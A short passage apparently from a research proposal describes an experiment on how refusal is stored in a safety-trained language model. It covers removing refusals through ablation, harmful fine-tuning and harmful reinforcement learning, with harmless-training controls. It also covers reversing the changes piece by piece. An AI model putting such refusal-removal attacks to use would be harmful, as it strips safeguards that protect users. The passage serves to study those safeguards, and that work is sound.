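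To find out what each attack needs to change, the researchers would apply ablation, harmful fine-tuning and harmful reinforcement learning to copies of the safety-trained twin. They would run each attack several times, stopping every run at the same level of harmful compliance. They would also give other copies a similar amount of harmless training. If these copies still refuse, any changes they share with the attacked copies can't be enough to remove refusals.

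Finally, they would reverse each attack's changes one piece at a time. If a fine-tuned copy still complies after most of its changes are reversed, those changes were a side effect. If refusals return gradually as different pieces are reversed, removing them depended on changes in many places. The second result would support the view that refusal is more distributed across the model, but only if comparing the twins showed that safety training had changed those places too.
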